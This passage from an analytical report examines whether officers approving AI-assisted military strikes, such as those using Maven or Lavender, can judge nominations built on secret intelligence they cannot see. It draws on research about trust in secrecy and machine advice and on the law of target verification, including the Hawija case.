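The main American system of this kind is Maven Smart System. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use AI to find people and vehicles in drone video. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the name now covers a wider programme, and Maven Smart System is the Palantir-built software platform that combines many data feeds. The Joint Staff, the regional commands and parts of the intelligence agencies use it.

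In March 2026, heise online's *Palantir* reported that the Pentagon was making Maven the standard system. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

An officer can see on one screen data that used to be in several systems, but the restrictions on that data remain. Palantir's public documentation for Foundry, its commercial platform, describes markings that pass automatically from a dataset to anything computed from it, unless someone with the right permission stops them. There is no public account of whether Maven handles nominations the same way, or of how often anyone removes a marking so that an approver can read a nomination.

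The Pentagon has also tried to make data easier to obtain. In January 2026 it issued an AI strategy that lets its chief digital and AI office order the release of any department data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines (Department of War, 2026). Anyone who refuses the office's request for data must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. Under the strategy, intelligence data should receive "parallel treatment".

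An American approver might be able to use this policy, since deciding on a strike is a valid purpose. But the strategy is mainly about getting data to the people who build and operate AI systems, and it does not require anyone to show an approver the inputs to a nomination. If programs gain access to more reports while the approver's access stays the same, the approver is less likely to be allowed to see all the inputs. The policy also covers only the department's own data, so the third-party rule still applies to an ally's report.

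Another pilot project could affect classification labels. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported in October that the department would test Air Force software for managing classification decisions. According to a Pentagon memo, existing procedures have led to incorrect classifications and trapped data in separate systems. If the software reduced unnecessary NOFORN markings, allies would be able to read more nominations.

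Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a research organization in Washington, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes, including over-classification that keeps information from coalition partners. He also warned that it could mislabel information faster than people do, and that an adversary might piece together a secret from many separate releases. A NOFORN label wrongly applied to one report could bar coalition officers from every nomination that used it, and a label that was too loose could expose an informant through hundreds of nominations.

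### NATO's missing release rules

NATO finalized its purchase of a version of Maven in March 2025. NATO (2026) announced that the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. Janes reported that it had also received security accreditation for classified networks, and quoted the American colonel in charge as saying it could run "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities".

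Accreditation means the network is secure enough to hold classified material, but it does not determine which of the alliance's 32 members may see a particular result. In the alliance's announcement, a senior official said members had to share data securely "while respecting national sovereignty", which leaves each country free to withhold its own data.

Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer who is NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, said in May 2026 that the alliance needed new classification guides and new rules on releasing information. Lynch was speaking about intelligence from commercial companies, which members currently share through exceptions and workarounds, according to *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026).

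Lynch said that AI processing made the problem "significantly more complex". Besides who can share what, members have to agree on whose model to use, what data it was trained on, what assumptions are built into it and what level of confidence to require. The answers would help an approver too. For example, a Dutch officer who knew that a model had been trained to recognize headquarters only on footage of Afghan villages would have good reason to doubt its output for a house in a European town.

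Commercial satellite images should be easier to share than informants' reports, because a company can sell a licence that covers all 32 countries. If NATO still relies on workarounds to share those images, it is unlikely to have an easier way to share nominations that combine them with national secrets. However, Lynch's remarks are not direct evidence about targeting, and members may have classified arrangements for it.

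He also called for one common AI model and interface across the alliance. Under Bhatt and colleagues' strict rule, such a model could learn only from sensitive material that all 32 members may see, unless they agreed on exceptions. Tucker and Lawrence reported in *NATO aims to spur space industry, help militaries by joining data marketplace* (2026) that NATO joined a data marketplace in November 2026 intended to make buying and sharing information easier. More shared commercial data would let a common model learn more without using anyone's secret reports.

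### Whether approvers know a machine was involved

An approver who knows that a program produced a nomination can at least ask which feeds it used and when they were last updated. No public evidence shows whether American target folders must include this information. A folder could also omit the program's role without anyone meaning to hide it. If Maven highlights a house and an analyst agrees and writes it up, the folder may show only the analyst's nomination.

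The public often learns about such uses years later, if at all. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in Syria in October 2019 against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and badly injured a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the American military rejected his claim.

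Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi's account does not establish whether the commander knew that software had found the vehicle, or whether he was barred from seeing any of the evidence. The number of American strikes in which Maven helped is still classified. Outsiders cannot separate the strikes that used Maven from those that did not, which limits what anyone can conclude from Shabibi's finding that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there.

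In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) notes that members of Congress, who oversee the intelligence agencies, will not necessarily know whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report. Government lawyers may have trouble tracing what data a model learned from, especially if a contractor trained it. A lawyer advising an officer who approves strikes could have the same difficulty.

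In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. The officers knew that a machine had produced the names, but according to the magazine, the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence behind its choices. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

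The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the main problem was that they worked in haste and were not required to check the names. Their account does not show that secrecy rules kept them from the intelligence, or whether more senior commanders knew which names had come from Lavender.

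Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised similar concerns (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said approvers do not necessarily have the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards how a complex system reached a recommendation. An approver who was never allowed to see the inputs might be unable to learn what went wrong.

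### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the base, but Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two had appeared between 2013 and 2016. Press reports have pointed to outdated targeting data, and an old record could still have listed the building as part of the base.

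There is no public evidence that access limits contributed to the strike. They could have done so only if someone had newer information about the building that the people preparing or approving the strike were not allowed to see. But the wall was visible in images that Amnesty could study without a security clearance, so the Americans could have found out that the building was now separate from the base by comparing the old record with a recent picture.

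It is also unclear whether software nominated the school. The strike has become part of the debate about Maven, but a human analyst could have copied the same old entry into a folder. If a program did use the entry, the label rule would have preserved its restrictions without showing its age. An approver who received only a location and a score could not have seen that the record might be ten years old, even with permission to view every image of Minab.

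## How people judge a recommendation whose basis is hidden

An approver who cannot read the intelligence behind a target nomination must still decide how much to trust the nomination. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people respond to a "secret" label and, separately, how they respond to advice from a machine. Most participants were students or members of the public, though two recent studies recruited future or senior American officers.

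### The secrecy heuristic

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) argued in *The Secrecy Heuristic* that people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. In three experiments, they varied whether participants thought a piece of information was secret or public.

The first experiment used 97 Americans recruited online, according to *How secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press article on the research. Each participant played a State Department adviser and decided whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. For each politician, participants had one favourable and one unfavourable fact, for example that he had handled a border dispute well but seemed to be a crook. Some participants thought the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and the rest thought the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were labelled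 secret and 3.01 when the favourable ones were. The label lowered support in one group and raised it in the other, so its effect compared with no label was probably about a quarter of a point.

In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, and only one had a "declassified" stamp. Students who thought the council's paper had been secret rated its quality 8 out of 11 on average, compared with 6.89 among those who thought it had always been public.

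Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives combined averages for the two papers of 7.46 when secret and 6.93 when public. If the two groups of students were the same size, these figures imply that the secret stamp made almost no difference to ratings of the State Department's paper. The researchers described the result more broadly in a newspaper article quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, writing that most participants thought whichever paper had been classified was more accurate and better reasoned.

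In the third experiment, participants again rated a National Security Council document more highly when they thought it was secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions were based on secret information. Of the results, this last one is closest to the situation of an officer judging a nomination that analysts have made from closed reports.

The samples in the first two experiments were small and the effects modest. There is no well-known attempt at a direct replication. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) tested a related idea in two survey experiments on nationally representative samples. It found that when unnamed officials reveal part of a secret, public support for using force can rise because people infer that the policy is working. This result fits the theory, but the experiments measured support for a policy, not the perceived quality of a report.

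A commenter on Richey's article signed as Dick Heuer, the name of a former CIA officer who wrote a standard book on analysts' biases. He argued that preferring secret information is a bias only if secret reports are wrong more often than public ones, and said nobody had shown that. Kristan Wheaton, who runs the blog, replied that participants had rated the same information differently because of its label. Both points can be true. An officer who has found secret reports more reliable than newspapers has a reason to trust the next one, but that reason weakens if agencies also mark ordinary material "secret", as several official inquiries have said they do.

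All of these participants could read what they were rating, but the officer deciding on the "assessed headquarters" cannot. The officer may trust a report more because it is secret, or less because nobody will show it to them, and the experiments do not show which.

### Following a machine's advice

People can rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject it when it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

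In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 members of the public from nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

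Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Telling them that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", and was not still being tested, raised the rate by less than two percentage points. Harder rounds, in which a whole feature of the aircraft could be hidden, raised it by three or four points. Participants with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of those with the least background and 16 per cent of those with the most.

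In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, were given the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill. The cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference.

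Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure may be misleading. It is based on 516 cadet trials, but the experiment would have produced only about 524 easy rounds with AI advice in total, given 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. The 516 therefore seem to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, many cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had already chosen the right answer and kept it.

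Military training may explain why the cadets were harder to mislead, but the comparison cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, most were men, and they answered three years after the public did. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the public's 52 per cent. More importantly for approvers, the main comparison left out the harder rounds because participants could not always verify the advice in them, and those rounds are closer to the situation of an officer who cannot open a report.

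In a laboratory study by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), people did much worse with advice they could not check. In the first experiment, 135 participants briefly saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and never told them whether their answers were right.

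The robot agreed or disagreed with participants at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 per cent on first answers to 54 per cent. Participants were more likely to switch when their first answer was wrong than when it was right, so they were not following the robot blindly. If they had switched at the same rate in both cases, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent.

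The participants who switched were no more confident afterwards than before. They deferred to the robot while still unsure, and an approver might do the same when a program's score conflicts with what the video seems to show. However, the researchers designed the task to make people feel the stakes of a decision to kill, not to resemble real military targeting.

Some people trust a machine because they assume it has more information than they do. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2020 experiment in which participants had to pick a terrorist from a group of people. None of those who worked without AI picked person C, but 35 per cent did after hearing that an AI had identified C. One explained that AI "has access to virtually everything on the net". An approver is often right to assume that the program draws on more reports than they have seen, but those extra reports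 may be poor, or the program may have combined them badly.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, the officers read descriptions of AI systems whose features varied at random and said how far they would trust each one to help with strategic decisions. They trusted a system more when it was precise, left people some control, served a non-lethal purpose or came under international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that officers defer to machines uncritically. But the survey did not test what officers would do, and those who describe sensible standards can still accept a bad nomination when they are tired.

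Over-reliance can also come from orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an armed force tells its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote the procedure, even if each officer follows it without bias. They apply this to Israel's Lavender system, arguing that the army's use of it reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. They also think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

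### Secrecy and machine advice together

None of these experiments told participants that the evidence behind a machine's advice was secret, so any claim about the combined effect of secrecy and machine advice is an inference from separate studies. A secret label and a belief that the machine has wide access to information might reinforce each other, leading an officer to give a score based on secret reports more weight than either would alone. But the West Point cadets were quick to take testing into account, and an officer trained to ask about it might distrust a score because nobody will explain it.

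Researchers could test how officers judge such recommendations by giving serving officers the same target nominations, already known to be right or wrong, and varying only whether a person or a program made them and whether the supporting reports were available, withheld or nonexistent.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even an unbiased approver can get the probability wrong, because combining a score with visible evidence requires facts about the hidden evidence that the approver does not have.

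Take a building that has a 20 per cent chance of being a headquarters before anyone looks at the evidence, or odds of 1 to 4. The approver can watch drone video of armed men at the door. Such a scene is six times as likely at a headquarters as at another building, so the video has a likelihood ratio of 6. A secret report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two are independent, meaning that they could not have gone wrong for the same reason, the ratios multiply:

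odds = (1/4) × 6 × 4 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 6/7, or 86 per cent. A program that has used both the video and the report correctly will give this score.

The approver now sees the program's score of 86 per cent, then watches the video and sees armed men. They may treat the video as new evidence, although the program has already used it. If they do, they multiply the odds by six again and reach 36 to 1, or 97 per cent.

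The secret report could also come from an allied analyst who watched the same drone video and wrote that the building had armed guards. In that case the report adds no new evidence, and the correct odds are (1/4) × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60 per cent. A program with no record of the report's source will still give 86 per cent.

| | Secret report is independent | Secret report repeats the video |
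| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct probability | 86% | 60% |
| Program's score, if it assumes independence | 86% | 86% |
| Approver's estimate after counting the video again | 97% | 97% |

The approver sees the same video and the same score whether the secret reports are independent or copies. If they approve every building like this one, they will be wrong about one in seven when the reports are independent and two in five when they are copies. An approver who has counted the video twice expects to be wrong about one in 37.

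An approver who ignores the score relies on the video alone and always arrives at 60 per cent, which is too low whenever the secret report is sound. To get the right answer, they need to know whether the score already includes the video and whether the report had a separate origin, but a reliability grade such as B2 shows neither.

Holbrook's experiment suggests that people treat a machine's agreement as extra evidence. When the robot agreed with them, participants who kept their answer became 16 per cent more confident on average, although the agreement was random. Their reaction was partly reasonable, because the researchers had described the robot's opinion as an independent assessment. An approver may assume that a machine's assessment is independent without being told so.

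### The case for deferring

An approver who cannot check a nomination may still do better to accept it than to trust their own judgement. Suppose a system identifies headquarters correctly 90 per cent of the time, an officer working from the visible evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the officer wrong in 22.5 per cent of cases (0.90 × 0.25), and the reverse is true in 7.5 per cent (0.10 × 0.75), so the system is right in three out of four disagreements. An officer who always follows their own view instead of the system's lowers accuracy from 90 to 75 per cent.

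The officer should overrule the system only when they are more likely to be right than it is, for example when they know that a building changed hands last week and the system's data are a month old. But people overestimate how often they are in that position. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were too confident in their own information. The most accurate policy let the AI decide when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's full prediction.

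Lushenko cites other research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. In a military case that supports the same side of the argument, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

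Deferring to a better-informed ally can also be reasonable. American agencies had read reports about Hawija that the Dutch officers had not, and a Dutch pilot who overruled them on instinct would probably have been wrong more often than right about which buildings Islamic State was using. The Danes turned down some missions on quality grounds, but they had an intelligence officer to make that judgement.

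However, researchers in the fact-checking experiment could look up the answers, and mistakes harmed nobody. A strike decision combines several questions, and an ally or a program that is excellent at finding headquarters may be poor at predicting how many people live next door. Even with a perfect probability, the approver must still decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and their own government may disagree with the ally's about that.

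Deferring also makes the approver a weaker check. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So an officer who rightly trusts a good system most of the time will struggle to catch its rare mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot air defence missiles, which killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and the established practice was to rely on its automatic settings.

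### What a track record would have to contain

The argument for deferring holds only if the system or ally is more accurate, and the robot in Holbrook's experiment was not. An approver who cannot see the evidence needs another way to tell a good adviser from a bad one, and the obvious one is to check the adviser's past results.

A useful record of a program's past accuracy would cover the same kind of target, in similar places and with similar data. A success rate for tanks in open desert is a poor guide to how well the program identifies headquarters in a crowded town. The record would also compare the program's scores with outcomes. If the program gives each of a hundred buildings an 86 per cent chance of being a headquarters, about 86 of them should turn out to be one.

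The share of flagged buildings that are real targets also depends on how common real targets are in the test. A program might recognize 90 per cent of headquarters and wrongly flag 10 per cent of other buildings. In a test where half the buildings are headquarters, 90 per cent of those it flags are correct. In a town where one building in fifty is a headquarters, only about 16 per cent of the same program's flags are correct, because there are 49 other buildings it could wrongly flag for every headquarters. An approver who has heard only "90 per cent accurate" would badly overestimate how often its flags are correct there.

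A short record, even a perfect one, cannot rule out a substantial error rate. A Ukrainian commander who has checked fifty locations supplied by the Americans and found every one correct can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 6 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 correct results in a row. The locations checked would also have to be a fair sample, not just the targets within reach of a Ukrainian drone.

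The record should also show who was right when the system and its users disagreed. A system can be more accurate than its users overall but less accurate about one kind of building, such as schools near military bases.

No public evidence shows that approvers receive records like this for targeting software. The phrase "extensive testing and training" swayed the West Point cadets, although it came with no figures. An officer might respond the same way to a reassuring sentence in a manufacturer's brochure.

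Allies do not always share the results of earlier strikes either. U.S. Central Command did not tell the Dutch about the Mosul allegation in 2017, so they had one less reason to doubt American targeting when their aircraft returned to the campaign the next year. In some cases there may be no record to share, because a force can count a destroyed building as a success without finding out whether it was a headquarters.

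## Whether an approver may lawfully rely on evidence they cannot see

An officer who approves a strike has a legal duty to check the target, even when it may be sensible to defer to a better-informed ally. The law of armed conflict requires the officer to do everything "feasible" to make sure that the target is military, but not to read every report in person. Lawyers disagree about whether a report in a compartment the officer is not cleared to access counts as information the officer should have used.

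### The duty to verify

The duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, not civilians or civilian property. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and must not attack if they should expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

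The treaty does not define "feasible". When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the word meant "practicable or practically possible", considering all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. The Netherlands and several other countries made similar declarations. For example, watching a missile launcher for a week is not feasible if it will be gone within the hour.

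Protecting an informant is also a military consideration, so a government could argue that it was not feasible to show an officer the electrician's original report on the house in Mill Street. But the danger to the electrician does not prevent a cleared colleague from checking the report or telling the officer that the information dates from January.

Britain also declared that commanders have to decide on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". A strike does not become unlawful because of facts that emerge years later. Defensiestaf applied this approach to the Mosul strike and concluded that the building was a legitimate military target on the information available in 2016, but not on what investigators know now, because civilians lived there.

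However, an approver cannot accept information without question. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, quotes an influential but non-binding 1987 commentary on the protocol from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). According to the commentary, people who decide on attacks depend on what others tell them and cannot be expected to know the target personally. But if they have even slight doubt, they must call for more information, and someone must make "a serious check of its accuracy".

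### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including the Netherlands and all the Five Eyes countries except the United States, which signed it but never ratified it. Israel and Iran are not parties either.

Article 57 formally covers wars between states, but the campaign against Islamic State was a war against an armed group. The ICRC concluded in its 2005 study that the duty to verify applies in both kinds of war under customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

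The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, revised in July 2023, sets out the American position. Earlier editions denied that the law required commanders to presume civilian status in cases of doubt. The revised text requires them to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. It also gives more space to the duty to take feasible precautions to verify a target. Commanders still make these judgements in good faith, on the information available to them.

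The manual sets out the department's view of the law and is not a statute. Under it, though, an American officer who receives only a location and a label still has the difficult task of deciding whether the label is enough "information" to overcome the presumption.

### Available to whom?

Suppose an American agency holds a compartmented report that a family rented the targeted house in February. The American officer who approves the strike is not cleared for that compartment and never learns of the report. The strike may have been lawful if "available" information means information available to the officer. But if it means information available to the United States, the country may have broken the law, because its staff held a report that should have stopped the attack.

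The wording of the declarations favours the officer. Britain referred to information available "to them", meaning commanders and others responsible for an attack, and Austria declared that the information "actually available" at the time of the decision was decisive. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer whom Voss quotes, writes that a decision rests on the officer's interpretation of the available information, which may be wrong without the officer knowing.

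Several cases support this view. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of the charge of devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly judged the devastation necessary on the facts as they appeared to him. In the 2003 *Galić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected.

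The closest case is NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building as a target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms procurement office. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

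There is also a practical argument that it would be unfair to convict a commander because of a file they could not see, since no commander can read everything their government holds.

However, these cases mostly concern individual criminal guilt, and a state can break the law even if none of its officers commits a crime. Article 57 covers those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them. If the analysts who compile a target folder count as planners, the information available "to them" includes reports the approver never saw.

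The state also chooses its own secrecy rules. If withholding a report from the approver made a strike lawful, a government could protect itself by keeping its approvers ignorant. Under the general law of state responsibility, the conduct of every state body counts as the state's own, and a government cannot use its domestic rules to excuse breaking an international obligation. The legal scholar Asaf Lubin argued in *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (2022) that lawyers concentrate on the reasonable commander and pay too little attention to the agencies that supply the intelligence.

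The best judicial support for this view comes from outside the law of war. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army after officials told them, wrongly, that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *McCann* (1995) that the soldiers had honestly believed what they were told and had not themselves violated the right to life. But it found that Britain had violated it, partly because the authorities did not allow enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

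*McCann* concerned a peacetime operation, where the rules on killing are stricter than in war, so a court could decline to follow it in a wartime case. Judging the soldiers separately from the state, as *McCann* did, still makes sense when information is held in secret compartments. It is fair to judge an officer on what they knew or could have found out, and a state on whether it passed the information it held to someone who could stop the strike. No international court appears to have decided whether a compartmented report counts as available to the state for this purpose.

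The argument is harder to extend to a whole coalition because each member state answers for its own conduct. The CIA's remark about the neighbourhood at Hawija was available to the United States, but the Netherlands never possessed it. For the Netherlands, the question is whether it could feasibly have asked for such information, sent someone qualified to ask, or read public reports about displaced people in the town.

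### The officer, the state and the ally

An officer who approves a strike on a mistaken belief will rarely be guilty of a war crime. Deliberately attacking civilians is a crime, but under the statute of the International Criminal Court an honest mistake of fact can mean that the officer lacked the required intent. The judges in *Galić* held that recklessness was enough for guilt but negligence was not. An officer who suspects that families live in a house and avoids asking for fear of the answer is therefore at greater risk of conviction than one who asks and receives a false assurance.

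In 2009, the German colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, in Afghanistan. An informant had repeatedly told Klein's staff by phone that only insurgents were there. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. Prosecutors closed the criminal case, and in 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected relatives' claims for compensation, finding that Klein had used the means of reconnaissance available to him.

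The approver's state has wider duties than the approver. The committee that examined the embassy bombing also wrote, in a passage Voss cites, that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about targets. A government that sends an officer to approve strikes without the access or staff to judge them may fail in that duty, even if the officer does everything possible.

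The Dutch cabinet came close to describing such a failure in its letter to parliament about Hawija, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025). The Netherlands had left relevant posts empty, so it could judge only in the last phases of targeting whether the coalition had followed the correct procedures, which is not the same as verifying the target.

An ally that helps to plan or approve an attack has its own duty to verify the target. The Americans helped to plan and approve the Hawija attack, so any responsibility they have does not depend on what the Dutch did.

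An ally that only supplies intelligence falls under a different rule, which covers aiding another state's wrongful act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this rule in Article 16 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and the International Court of Justice treated it as customary law in 2007. The ally is responsible if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful and the act would also be wrongful if the ally committed it. The commission's commentary adds that the ally must intend to help bring the act about, though lawyers disagree about how strictly to apply this requirement.

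Most intelligence mistakes would not meet these conditions, because a service that trusts an informant's report of a "headquarters" does not know that the building is a family home. Deliberate ignorance may be different. In a 2016 paper for the research institute Chatham House, the lawyer Harriet Moynihan argued that a state should not escape responsibility by avoiding evidence of what its help will lead to. The rule can also apply to a government that passes intelligence to an ally it believes is acting illegally. That was reportedly why Britain withheld intelligence on suspected drug boats.

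The rule against aiding another state's wrongful act leaves a gap when the supplier of intelligence knows more than the approver. Suppose an allied service knew about children's clothes on a washing line at the target but left them out of the intelligence it shared, and a Dutch officer took every feasible precaution before approving the strike. If the Netherlands then broke no rule, there was no wrongful act for the ally to aid. Relatives of the family killed would need another basis for a claim against the ally, such as the duty under the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the law, and states disagree about how much that duty requires.

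### The Dutch cases

In June 2007, during the battle of Chora in Afghanistan, Dutch forces bombed a walled compound where they knew civilians lived. The government argued that the Taliban were using the compound for military purposes, but the district court in The Hague held the State liable for compensation because it had not made clear enough why it believed this (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2022).

The ruling was about proof, so it does not settle whose information counts as "available". But it suggests that a government relying on secret intelligence can lose a case if it cannot produce enough of that intelligence in court.

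The same court is hearing the Hawija case. Survivors and relatives sued the State in February 2022, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands*. The foundation, which helps fund the case, gives the number of claimants as 25 in one place and 11 in another. The claimants do not dispute that the car bomb factory was a military target, but they argue that the State failed to assess the risk to civilians properly and knew or should have known that the harm would be disproportionate.

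Before the main hearing, the court told the State to specify what defence officials, including the red card holders, had known about the risk of secondary explosions, and to state exactly where confidentiality prevented an answer. At the hearing in October 2023, the State said that the military had carefully studied the pattern of civilian life around the factory and expected damage to only one neighbouring building. According to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, the State said it could not produce the target folder, or estimates from similar strikes, because most of this was classified American information.

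The judges in the Hawija bombing case were not satisfied that the military had taken sufficient precautions (DutchNews.nl, *Judges want more information in Hawija bombing case*, 2024). On 17 January 2024 they ordered the State to provide more explanation and documents to support its claim that the military could not have known the bombs would hit civilians. They are therefore examining what the officers could have known as well as what they did know.

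A separate panel of judges was to decide whether the State had good reason to withhold the classified material. If the panel finds that it did, the court may have to judge the strike without the American file, much as the red card holders did. PAX, which campaigns on behalf of the victims, took the order to mean that the Netherlands can no longer shift responsibility to its allies and needs full access to the information behind its strikes. That reading goes further than the order itself, which was interim and called for more evidence.

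Some of the argument over documents has been secret. In June 2024 the defence minister sent parliament a letter, which only members may read, about the supply of information in the case, according to a notice in the Tweede Kamer's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2024).

In the Ministerie van Defensie's *Wederhoor Defensie Hawija*, the Dutch government told journalists that it denies liability because it considers the factory a legitimate target. This defence addresses only part of the claim, since an attack on a legitimate target is still unlawful if the attacker fails to take feasible precautions or should expect excessive civilian harm.

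The Hawija case was still pending in May 2026, when officials advised the minister in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Toelichting BOOS-uitzending over Hawija, april 2026* (2026) that a ruling could lead to compensation for individuals. The government has apologized and paid for help to the community, but in June the minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, again refused voluntary payments to individuals. She said they could set a precedent and would be hard to distribute fairly, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026). The claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, had listed no Hawija judgment in their *News 2026* (2026) by 27 November, so the case is probably still undecided.

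On 25 March 2026, by contrast, the defence ministry sent the Mosul families its findings, apologized and offered compensation, according to *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul* by Prakken d'Oliveira, the firm that represents them. The firm blames incorrect American intelligence. Defensiestaf did not blame the Dutch staff and left any question of criminal liability to prosecutors, who had joined its investigators on their visit to the site. The offer does not establish that the strike was illegal, but it shows that a state can offer compensation for a mistake without blaming the officer who approved it.

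### When to ask, refuse or refer

In the first version of the Mill Street example, the target folder for the house looks complete. It contains recent photographs, two apparently separate sources, an estimate of civilian harm and votes to concur from the agencies. The officer may normally rely on it, even if the sources' names and the original reports are secret. If another agency had a report about a family in the house that was missing from the folder, the officer would probably still have acted lawfully, but it would be harder to say whether the state had.

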